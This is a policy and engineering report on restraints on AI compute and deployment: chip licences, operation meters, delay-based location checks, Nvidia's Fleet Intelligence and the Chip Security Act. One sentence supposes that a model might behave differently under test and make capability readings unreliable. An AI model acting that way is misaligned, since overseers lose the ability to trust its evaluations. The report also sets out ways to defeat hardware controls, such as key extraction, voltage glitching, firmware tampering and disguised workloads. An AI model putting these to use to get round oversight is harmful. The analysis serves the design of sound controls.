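# Tamper-resistant and independently calibrated restraints on AI deployment and compute access

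## What a restraint on AI is made of

A restraint on AI is a mechanism that measures something about an AI system or the computers it uses, and blocks or slows the activity when the measurement reaches a set limit. Engineers have designed chips that stop working unless an outside authority keeps renewing their permission to run. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, can suspend customers who break their rules. AI developers screen the requests that reach their models, and some have written policies under which they hold back a new model if tests show that it can do something too dangerous.

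Governments have concentrated on computing power because training an advanced model takes a great deal of it and large installations are hard to hide. Training runs on AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which are chips built to do AI arithmetic in bulk. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it puts extra duties on the developer. Developers supply these figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms that could give such rules a firmer basis. It found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including operation counters and off-switches inside the chip, were among the least mature.

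The restrained party is the person, company or system that a restraint limits. It often has a reason to defeat the restraint, and in many designs the restraint is also in its own building.

### The parts and who holds them

Every restraint has a gauge, the part that measures, and a threshold, the value at which the restraint acts. A person or a mechanism compares the gauge's reading with the threshold and decides whether to act. An actuator then carries out the decision by cutting the power, slowing a chip or refusing a request. A casing, which may be a metal box or a set of access rules, protects these parts, and a log records what happened. The calibrator is the person or body that checks the gauge and the threshold against a trusted reference and corrects them.

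For each part, it matters who physically possesses it, who can change its settings, and who pays for its upkeep. Even a perfect gauge does no good if the party it measures can change the threshold, and a complete log does little good if nobody outside that party reads it.

### The alcohol ignition interlock

An alcohol ignition interlock is a breath tester wired into a car so that the engine won't start until the driver gives a sober breath sample. American courts and licensing agencies impose it on people convicted of drunk driving. It is a good worked example because the device sits in the driver's own car, where the driver can try to tamper with it at any time.

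The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the performance standard for interlocks, *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013). The standard is voluntary, but many states build on it, and the California DMV treats it as the minimum for a certified device. NHTSA sets the threshold for testing at 0.02 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath and lets each state choose its own for drivers. In 2013 it put off deciding whether to test devices itself, so manufacturers kept certifying their own interlocks and states kept judging whether they conformed. Because no sensor is exact at the threshold, the accuracy test uses samples on either side of it, at 0.008 and 0.032, and none in between. A device can pass even if it wrongly blocks the car once in 20 tries at 0.008 and wrongly lets it start once in 20 tries at 0.032, but it must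 never block the car when the sample contains no alcohol.

NHTSA distinguishes two ways of beating an interlock. Tampering means disabling, disconnecting or adjusting the device. Circumvention means leaving it intact and getting round it, for example with filtered breath or by push-starting the car. NHTSA requires seals that show when someone has disconnected the unit from the ignition, and a log that records every attempt to start the car, the alcohol reading each time and any interference. Manufacturers have gone further than the standard to prevent circumvention. Many interlocks make the driver hum while blowing, to confirm that a person is providing the sample. Intoximeters, a maker of breath testers, complained that NHTSA's tests did not cover these techniques at all. NHTSA kept the old tests and declined to write new criteria while the technology was still changing quickly. That is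 a fair reason, but it means a device can pass by resisting only older methods of circumvention.

Calibration means checking a gauge and its threshold against a trusted reference and correcting them. Calibration drift is the growing gap between what a gauge or threshold was set to capture and what it captures now. NHTSA allows for drift in ignition interlocks by requiring them to stay accurate for at least 37 days without adjustment, which covers 30 days of use and a seven-day countdown to lockout. Each state decides how often the driver must bring the car in for calibration. If the driver misses the date, the interlock gives warnings and then keeps the engine from starting.

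The Virginia Administrative Code's *Calibration and monitoring visit* requires a service company to check the car at least every 30 days. A technician feeds the device a sample of known alcohol content, between 0.030 and 0.050, and takes two readings no more than five minutes apart. Each reading must fall within 10% of the true value or within 0.003, whichever is smaller. The sample must be traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, so the company cannot set its own reference standard. The technician also inspects the wiring, and the company sends the log to the state programme within 24 hours.

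California allows up to 60 days between service visits for an ignition interlock. Legislators set that interval, in section 13386 of the California Vehicle Code, to maximise checks for tampering, not because of any limit of the sensor. Section 23575 requires the installer to tell the court about any attempt to remove, bypass or tamper with the device. Alcohol Countermeasure Systems, a manufacturer, had made a related point to NHTSA, that how often the authorities want to see a driver is a matter of supervision, separate from how long the device's sensor stays accurate.

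So the driver has the sensor, the wiring and the car, while the state controls the threshold, the reference, the timetable and where the log goes. One weakness is that Virginia's drivers pay the company that calibrates their devices. They may also be able to choose it, since a clause that stops debtors from moving to another provider seems to imply that everyone else may move. Strictly independent calibration is done by someone whom the restrained party does not choose, does not pay and cannot overrule. The interlock clearly meets only the last condition. Virginia compensates by capping the fee, approving the calibration equipment and requiring a reference that neither the driver nor the company controls.

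Designers also have to decide whether the activity stops when the restraint breaks (fail-closed) or continues (fail-open). Interlock manufacturers disagreed about this when NHTSA proposed limits on emergency overrides, which start the car without a breath test. Consumer Safety Technology objected that an override would let a drunk driver start the car. LifeSafer, a competitor, thought a broken device was exactly when a driver should have one. NHTSA left the matter to the states. It had also proposed allowing only 20 seconds to restart a stalled engine without a new test, but went back to three minutes after conceding that cars sometimes stall on railway tracks.

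The best evidence of an effect concerns the laws that require interlocks. In *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes*, Teoh, Fell and colleagues (2021) counted drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more in fatal American crashes from 2001 to 2019. They compared them with drivers in fatal crashes where nobody was impaired, in the same state and quarter. Laws that covered every convicted drunk driver were associated with 26% fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes than no law at all, and laws that covered only repeat offenders with 9% fewer. These are associations, and they measure the device only indirectly, because many offenders ordered to install an interlock never do, and the prospect of one may deter people with no conviction. For the device itself, Teoh and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found 64% less reoffending while it was installed. None of these figures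 separates the effect of the breath test from that of the regular visits to the technician.

### From the car to the chip

A chip that needs a licence has much the same parts. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a version in which the chip can use up its licence as it performs operations, and then slows down or switches off. The chip's owner would have a reason to forge licences, so the chip needs a way to verify that a licence is genuine.

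Digital signatures let the chip check that a licence is genuine. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a string of digits from the text of the licence. Anyone with the matching public key can check the string, but only the secret key can produce it, and changing one character of the licence makes the check fail. A signature alone does not stop the owner from reusing a genuine licence, so the chip also generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the issuer must include it in the licence before signing. The chip rejects an old licence because it contains an old nonce.

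The checking circuit also depends on a root of trust, the small component on which every other check relies. This is typically a key that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon so that nobody can rewrite it later. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture, and at start-up the chip confirms that its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, carries a valid signature. The root of trust also supports attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it runs, which an outsider can check. Attestation gives a distant regulator roughly what the interlock technician gets by looking under the dashboard, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

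The table compares the licensed chip with a developer's capability limit, a rule that halts a model's release when tests find a specified dangerous ability.

| Part | Chip that needs a licence | Developer's limit on release |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge | Operation counter, in the owner's building | Capability tests, mostly in the developer's hands |
| Threshold | Size of the allowance; the licence issuer sets it | Level of ability in a policy that the developer writes |
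| Decision | Circuit that checks the licence and the remaining allowance | The developer's management |
| Actuator | Circuit that slows or halts the chip | The same management, by withholding the model |
| Casing | Hardened circuitry or a sealed enclosure | Internal rules and access controls |
| Log | Usage records and attestations; the issuer sees what the chip transmits | Test records; the developer chooses what to publish |
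| Calibrator | Vacant: such chips are still at the design stage | Outside testers, where the developer admits them |

The chip has the same problem as the interlock: the device is on the restrained party's premises, while the settings are somewhere else. Better locks are a sensible answer to that, but they do little for the limit on release, because a developer can change its own threshold by editing a document. Outside checks exist, but Ansari notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release by agreement with developers and without a legal mandate.

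Drift also takes a different form in AI, where the threshold becomes outdated rather than the instrument aging as a breath sensor does. The EU's threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP while the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability.

### Who is on the other side

The restrained party may be a chip owner, a cloud customer, a developer or a model, and each controls different things. A chip owner has the hardware and unlimited time to work on it. A cloud customer never touches the machine. The provider already records chip-hours and power draw for billing and can close the account, which is why Ansari classes this restraint as deployable today. The customer can escape it by moving to another provider, a laxer jurisdiction or a private data centre. A developer controls the tests and the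 policy. A model has no access to the casing, but the gauge measures the model's own behaviour, so a model that behaved differently under test would make the reading unreliable. One company can occupy several of these positions. A developer with its own data centre is also a chip owner, and it operates the restraints on its models while being restrained itself.

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter without authorization. Tamper-evident hardware keeps a lasting sign that someone has altered it. NHTSA wants this from the interlock's seals, although it calls them "tamper proof". Tamper-responsive hardware reacts to tampering immediately, for instance by erasing its keys. CNAS argues that an enclosure can deter tampering without being impregnable, provided that opening it is expensive enough or likely enough to destroy the chip.

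How much protection is enough depends on the attacker, and Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors, who want to avoid fees or reporting duties, mostly attack the logic by modifying badly protected firmware, disguising their workloads or looking for flaws in the licence check. Existing techniques can deal with them, at least in principle. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can attack the hardware with equipment that anyone can buy. They may work out a secret key from tiny variations in a chip's power consumption, or disrupt the supply voltage just as the chip checks its licence, so that the check goes wrong. One published off-switch design allows about 40,000 transistors for each security block, which Ansari considers tight once engineers add the usual defences against such attacks.

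States are the top tier. Their laboratories can open a chip and rewire single circuits with a focused ion beam. Doing this to thousands of chips would be uneconomic even for a state, so Ansari worries more about a backdoor inserted at the design stage or in the factory, which would reach a whole production run. Ansari therefore proposes that cheating should cost the lower two tiers more than compliance does, and that it should leave traces when a state does it, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations they cannot physically prevent. Someone has to come and look for those traces, and the interlock programmes arrange such visits every month or two.

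A design has to name the tier of attacker it is meant to withstand, because the same protection can be adequate against one attacker and worthless against another. Nvidia, for example, built the H100's security features to keep cloud tenants out of one another's data. A report by the research organisation RAND, quoted by Ansari, found that these features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack, so a regulator who read "secure" on the data sheet would be wrong to rely on them against a smuggler with a workshop. Designing for a stronger attacker than necessary takes extra chip area, power and years of engineering. The tiers rank people by their money and laboratory equipment, so they do not cover an AI model, which would attack through software and through its conduct under test. A designer who wants to withstand those attacks has to describe that adversary separately.

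## Measuring how much computing is done, and where

A licence that expires after a set number of operations needs a reliable counter, and a rule that keeps advanced chips out of a country depends on someone knowing where the chips are. Measuring the amount of computing is harder than locating the chips. Engineers have proposed several meters for AI chips, but none that exists today could withstand tampering by a determined owner. They have already demonstrated a location check on Nvidia's H100, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would let the government require such checks.

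### Three ways to meter a chip

The cheapest way to measure a chip's computing is to use the counters already built into it. The H100 has performance counters that track its floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw and traffic with other chips. A RAND analysis that Ansari cites suggests adding logic that would cap these counts at a figure in the chip's licence. This would cost little, but the counters would be poorly protected against tampering by the owner. Nvidia built them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware, so someone who can alter the firmware may be able to alter the readings.

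A guarantee processor is a separate processor that monitors an AI chip and enforces agreed rules on its use. In *Part II* of their study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose protecting it with an enclosure that detects tampering. They roughly guess that developers would accept an added cost of up to 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it and 20% with high-level support, but the real cost could be higher. The owner has to get through the enclosure to reach the processor, but one successful break-in defeats the protection. Ansari adds that the processor may slow the chip, since all traffic has to pass through it, and that the published literature has not yet dealt with this.

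James Petrie has also proposed spreading thousands of small counting circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation, and each can block a piece of logic that the chip needs. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors would take up 400 million transistors, or only 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, but the manufacturer would have to design them into a new chip. An owner would have to disable a great many of the circuits to remove the limit. However, they are exposed across the chip's surface with no shared casing, and because they all use the same design, a flaw in its logic would affect every one of them.

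Ansari favours existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors where a regulator needs more assurance. This seems sensible, but when providers cooperate, counters improve precision more than they protect against false reporting. The provider controls both the counter and the billing records, so a provider willing to falsify its records could also falsify the counter.

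None of these meters is close to wide use. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build a guarantee processor into all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use in frontier development, a figure they take from the research institute Epoch AI. Until then, a developer could train on unmetered chips. Retrofitting would be quicker, for example by replacing the card that connects a chip to the network, but a retrofitted part may be easier for an attacker to detach. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies plan to build before 2030.

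### Counting one training run across many chips

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the total computation used to train a model, and frontier models are trained on many chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in training, 1,000 chips need about 290 days to reach the threshold. Each chip's counter records only that chip's share, so a regulator has to add up all the shares that went into one model, without including work for other models or counting anything twice.

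Double counting is a risk because the chips in a training run constantly pass results to one another. Suppose chip A performs 100 operations and sends the result to chips B and C. They perform 50 operations each and send their results to chip D, which performs 10. The true total is 210. But if every chip sends a running total with its result, D receives 150 from both B and C and gets 310, because A's 100 operations are counted twice. In real training, the same chips exchange results repeatedly, so this error would grow with every exchange.

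To avoid double counting, the meter has to record separate pieces of work and trace which results each one fed into. According to Ansari, the flexHEG design prevents double counting because the guarantee processor monitors all instructions and data passing to and from its chip. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed stronger version, the processor has direct access to the data path, so its monitoring does not rely on the AI chip's internal operation being trustworthy. Guarantee processors on different chips communicate over encrypted channels and verify one another's identity, so they can apply a rule to a workload that spans many chips.

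The other ingredient is a compute graph, a map showing which operations produced which results. Petrie and Aarne include a declared compute graph among their methods for checking a workload. With such a graph, the operations can be counted from the sizes of the matrices, because training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, and multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations. Each operation appears in the graph once, however many chips later use its result. In the example, D's record would hold separate entries for A (100), B (50), C (50) and D itself (10), which add up to the correct 210.

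The declaration is the weak point, because a developer could leave out operations or declare smaller matrices than the chips multiplied. The guarantee processor therefore has to compare the declared graph with the data it receives. Petrie and Aarne list an accurate compute graph among the projects that still need work. The graph also omits computing done outside the metered cluster, as when a developer trains a model partly on unmetered chips and then loads it onto metered ones. Ansari mentions a subtler version of this problem, distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output and so benefits from computing that does not appear in its own total.

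If these problems can be solved, a developer could prove to a rival or a foreign government that a training run had stayed under a limit, without showing anyone the model or the method.

### Estimating the work from outside the chip

Regulators can also measure computing more roughly, without new hardware, using the chip-hours in cloud providers' billing records. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to issue warnings as a customer's accumulated chip-hours approach a legal threshold, which doesn't require looking at the customer's data or code. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's top speed gives an upper limit on the operations performed, but it doesn't show whether the customer was training a model or forecasting the weather. A customer can also avoid a warning by splitting the work among several providers.

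A workload classifier is a program that uses outward signs to guess what kind of job a computer is running. Ansari reports that researchers trained classifiers on records from a computing cluster at MIT, including power consumption, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chips were. The classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. RAND suggests also measuring the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum, because AI workloads do this so often.

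The 95% figure comes from users who had no reason to hide what they were doing. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested classifiers against users who disguise their training as something else. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads the training over several providers. Disguise presumably slows training, since a chip doing decoy work has less time for it. A useful test would measure how much speed a developer has to give up to escape detection.

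Even if every user were honest, the classifier would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 jobs on a general-purpose cluster are AI training, and that the classifier misclassifies 5% of the jobs of each kind. It would flag 95 of the training jobs, along with 495 other jobs. Inspectors can use a classifier to decide where to look, but a regulator could hardly penalise anyone on its evidence alone.

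Power metering is cruder still, but the reading need not come from the chips' owner, because the electricity company usually has its own meter at a large data centre and its own reasons to keep it accurate. Large training runs also draw a lot of power for a long time. BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, equivalent to a steady 150 kilowatts. An inspector who knows how efficient the chips are can estimate the number of operations from the energy used. Infrared images can reveal the heat from undeclared sites.

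But climate models and molecular simulations also draw a lot of power for a long time. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based method would mistake such work for AI training, and argues that regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on the method. For now, a power meter can show that a large computing facility exists and give a rough upper limit on how much computing it does. Its readings can also contradict an owner's claim that the building is idle.

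### How a delay limits a distance

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip. Its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place. The chip must be able to sign messages with a secret key.

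The landmark starts a timer and sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip signs the nonce and returns it. The landmark checks the signature and stops the timer. Only the landmark measures the time, so the chip does not need an accurate clock.

Let *t* be the round-trip time, *d* the distance between landmark and chip, and *v* the highest speed at which a signal could travel. The signal has to cover the distance twice within the time *t*, so 2*d* cannot be more than *vt*. Therefore:

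*d* ≤ *vt* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. In a vacuum light travels at about 300,000 km a second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. A cautious verifier should use the larger figure, because radio signals travel at almost the vacuum speed and an owner could set up a radio link to shorten the delay.

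The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because indirect cable routes, router delays and the time the chip takes to compute its signature all lengthen *t*. It is safer for the verifier to repeat the test and keep the shortest time, without subtracting a typical time for computing the signature. If the verifier did subtract it, an owner who sped up that step could make the chip appear closer than it is.

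Delay added by a busy network or by the owner can only make a chip look farther away. A smuggler needs to make it look closer, which is hard because the chip cannot sign a nonce before receiving it. Placing a relay near the landmark does not help, since the relay has to forward the nonce to the distant chip and wait for the answer. A relay would work only if it held the chip's secret key and could sign on its own, so the method depends on keeping that key inside the chip.

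Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest province of China. If a chip responds to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, because even light in a vacuum could travel only 1,500 km each way in that time. If it responds in 20 milliseconds, the limit rises to 3,000 km and the test no longer rules China out. The chip could still be near the landmark, since a congested network can also delay the response. Verifiers therefore need landmarks close to where chips are supposed to be.

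A chip's failure to answer a location check proves little, because the chip may be broken, unplugged, behind a firewall or still in its box. It may also be in a smuggler's data centre with no internet connection, where it can still train models. A failed check therefore gives the verifier reason to question the owner, and someone has to decide in advance what happens if the owner has no good answer. An ignition interlock eventually locks out a driver who misses a service visit, but a failed location check has no such consequence unless a law or contract adds one.

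The speed of light is constant, so this gauge needs less recalibration than a compute threshold, but the landmarks still need checking. If a landmark's clock runs slow, it records too short a round trip and makes chips look closer than they are. An error in a landmark's stated position would distort every result. The chips' owner should therefore not run the landmarks.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that checks in software or firmware are easier to fake than checks in tamper-proof hardware. It argues that these weaker checks would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Whether they would depends on how the checks are attacked. Someone who extracts secret keys in a laboratory has to repeat the work for each chip, but a flaw in shared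 software could let an attacker defeat the checks on all of them at once.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between a chip's location, the legitimacy of its user, and the purpose of the computing. A Chinese company could rent chips that stay in Malaysia, and the chips would pass every location check.

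### What location checks would cost

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, produced the best-known early estimates in 2024. As Transformer reports them, the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and the world would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The annual cost may be lower, since the demonstration on H100 chips used servers that anyone can rent from Google. IAPS also thought the work could take as little as six months.

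The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that a bill requiring chip security mechanisms would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Almost all of this would pay for ten extra employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The estimate leaves out the cost of the mechanisms themselves because exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, and budget law does not treat new licence conditions as a mandate whose cost the office has to count.

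In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that signals from the chip were the cheapest option the bill allows. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports this finding, drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, but gives no figure. All of these estimates suggest that cost is a minor obstacle, at least for a software check that does not have to resist a skilled attacker.

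Chip companies have mostly objected on other grounds. In July 2025 trade associations asked Congress for a full feasibility review before it legislated. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, unproven and possibly unworkable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, saw the industry's position as a catch-22 because the associations wanted the technology validated worldwide before the law took effect but opposed the law that would lead to its worldwide use.

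Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia was more positive in private. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster, who wants the bill to pass, is the only source for this account. Still, it is consistent with other evidence. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips.

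The claim that location checks are infeasible now looks weak, but nobody has shown how well they work worldwide against owners who want to cheat. The industry also worries that foreign customers may distrust chips that report their location to an American company or government, and that some might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Engineering cannot settle this commercial concern, but Transformer notes that Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale, which limits the risk for now.

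### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that data-centre operators can use to monitor their chips. The operator installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background, on its servers. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the agent records each chip's location, temperature and power use, how busy it is, and how much data moves through its memory. The agent also checks that servers run the same software and settings, but it cannot switch a chip off.

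The agent's source code is open, so customers can inspect what it does. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the agent can read data but not change anything, and that it sends the data to an Nvidia cloud service. The agent works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only the last two get attestation, the signed proof of identity and configuration. Fleet Intelligence therefore monitors the H100, a Hopper chip, without that proof, even though the H100 has the keys for a signed location check.

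Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary tool, and Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling when operators could decline to take part. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia now required cloud companies in the region to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips.

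On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further, saying it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Export officials are meant to be able to use the tool's records in their audits. The timing was probably deliberate, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face three House committees the next day amid questions about whether its chips had reached China, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026).

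Nvidia left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the measure. TecnoAndroid notes that the company gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify location during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia did not disclose how it would enforce the requirement or what would happen to a company that refused. The figure of 100,000 chips measures how far the tool has spread and does not establish whether it has ever caught a diverted chip.

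The method of checking location matters most. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has developed software that estimates location from the chip's own data and from network delays. The customer has little opportunity to cheat if a trusted landmark measures the delay and the chip signs its answer. But the customer may be able to alter a program that runs on their own server to calculate and report the location, and open source code makes such a program easier to study. Nvidia has not made clear which method it will rely on for audits.

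The tool also lacks independence. Export rules restrain Nvidia as well as its customers, and Nvidia earns money from the sales that the tool is supposed to police. It wrote the software, runs the service and conducts the site inspections. The Commerce Department's audits provide an outside check, but they can be no more reliable than the records, and Nvidia has announced nothing that would let officials take their own measurements. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software, so even Nvidia's own data may be incomplete.

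### The Chip Security Act

Congress could require such checks by law. Members of both chambers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a revised version to the House's annual defence bill. The revised version would give the Commerce Department one year to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

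The text defines the mechanism broadly. It may be a periodic inspection or inventory at the customer's site, or a delay-based location check through a trusted landmark server. It may also be a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American company or another body that the department trusts. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about four options in the committee's March 2026 version and reads the bill as requiring only one of them, though Rehman disclaims any legal experience. On that reading, the department could carry out the law with inspections and paperwork, without requiring any chip to report its location.

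One clause states that nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which restricts a chip to a permitted area. The clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require such mechanisms, and does not ban them. A similar clause covers location checks that would need physical changes to the chip. If a check under the Act revealed a smuggled chip, the government could therefore prosecute people, but the chip would keep running.

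Huizenga's text is also softer than the committee's version on failed checks. In the March text that Rehman quotes, the department's final rule had to require a report whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. In the June text, the rule "may include" such a requirement, and owners get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This is a significant loss because the simplest way for a smuggler to evade the check is to unplug the chip, which leaves no trace except a failed check. If nobody has to report failed checks, the mechanism can catch only smugglers who leave their chips connected.

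The timetable has slipped too. The 2025 bill gave the department 180 days to require the basic mechanisms. The department would have two years to study stronger ones and up to two more to require them. Rehman objects that this is too slow, given how fast AI is advancing. The delay does give officials time to test the mechanisms, though they may not use it for that.

The Act had not become law by 4 December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, after the Senate had failed to open debate on its own. Leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a joint package. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the package, and its leaders had not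 yet released the final text. The Act's chances of becoming law were good, because Eastland's sources said it had changed little and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to go further next year by proposing licences for operating advanced processors. Under his proposal, each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

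## Licences that expire unless renewed

Foster's proposal is a form of offline licensing, in which a chip automatically stops working unless it holds a current licence. The owner can deliver the licence to the chip by any route, so the chip needs no live connection to the issuer. Researchers at CNAS and RAND proposed offline licensing in January 2024. James Petrie has since worked out two versions in detail, one for chips that customers already own and one that manufacturers would have to build into new chips.

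### The renewal protocol

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the protocol for a security block, one of the small counting circuits that he proposes to spread across a chip. It runs as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce. The owner sends it to the authoriser, the body that decides who may use the chip.
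3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its secret key and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with the authoriser's public key and confirms that the licence matches its nonce. If both checks succeed, it raises the allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation that the block permits lowers the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block stops the piece of logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

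The owner and the network can lose or delay these messages but cannot forge a licence, so nothing outside the block has to be trustworthy.

Petrie rejects the seemingly simpler approach of letting chips run freely and sending a stop command when needed, because no signal can be relied on to reach a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and off the internet. A smuggler could block a stop command by unplugging a cable. But an owner wants to receive a renewal and will carry it to the chip by hand if necessary, so the authoriser can stop the chip by not sending one. Engineers call this a deadman's switch. It is fail-closed, which means that a chip stops if its renewal is lost, even if its owner is honest.

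Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker has nothing to extract. But the authoriser then can't tell which chip generated a nonce. A dishonest customer could sell 100 chips, keep reporting that it has them, and obtain licences for nonces that the buyers send back. The authoriser could cap each customer's licences, but that would only limit how many chips run in the customer's name. It could also require the chip's attestation key to sign each nonce, but that key would be a secret on the chip that an attacker would want to extract.

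### The firmware version and the embedded version

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest licensing scheme that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. When the chip starts up or its licence runs out, it searches its memory for a new one. The new licence must contain that chip's identity number and have a higher licence number than any the chip has already used. The chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to its count of remaining cycles and runs until the count reaches zero.

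Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last a little under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Clock cycles measure time more than work, because an idle chip can use them up as fast as a busy one. They therefore suit a rule about who may run a chip, which is what Petrie had in mind, but would work poorly for limiting training compute.

The chip's record of used licences needs protection, because an owner who could restore it to an earlier state could reuse the same licence repeatedly. Petrie suggests keeping the record in eFuses, microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them available. If each licence used up one of 100 fuses, a chip that lasted five years could accept a new licence only every 18 days on average, so regulators could not make licences much shorter than that.

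The H100 checks its firmware's signature and, according to Nvidia's documentation, also refuses to load older versions. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. More than two years later, licensed chips are still at the design stage, so those estimates remain untested.

The firmware version also gives the manufacturer a great deal of power. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any sufficiently recent firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer, or a thief who stole its signing key, could therefore replace the regulator's key or remove the check altogether. Petrie argues that manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a licence, since they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing customers. He would have regulators sign licences and manufacturers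 only distribute them, but manufacturers could still bypass the regulators by signing new firmware.

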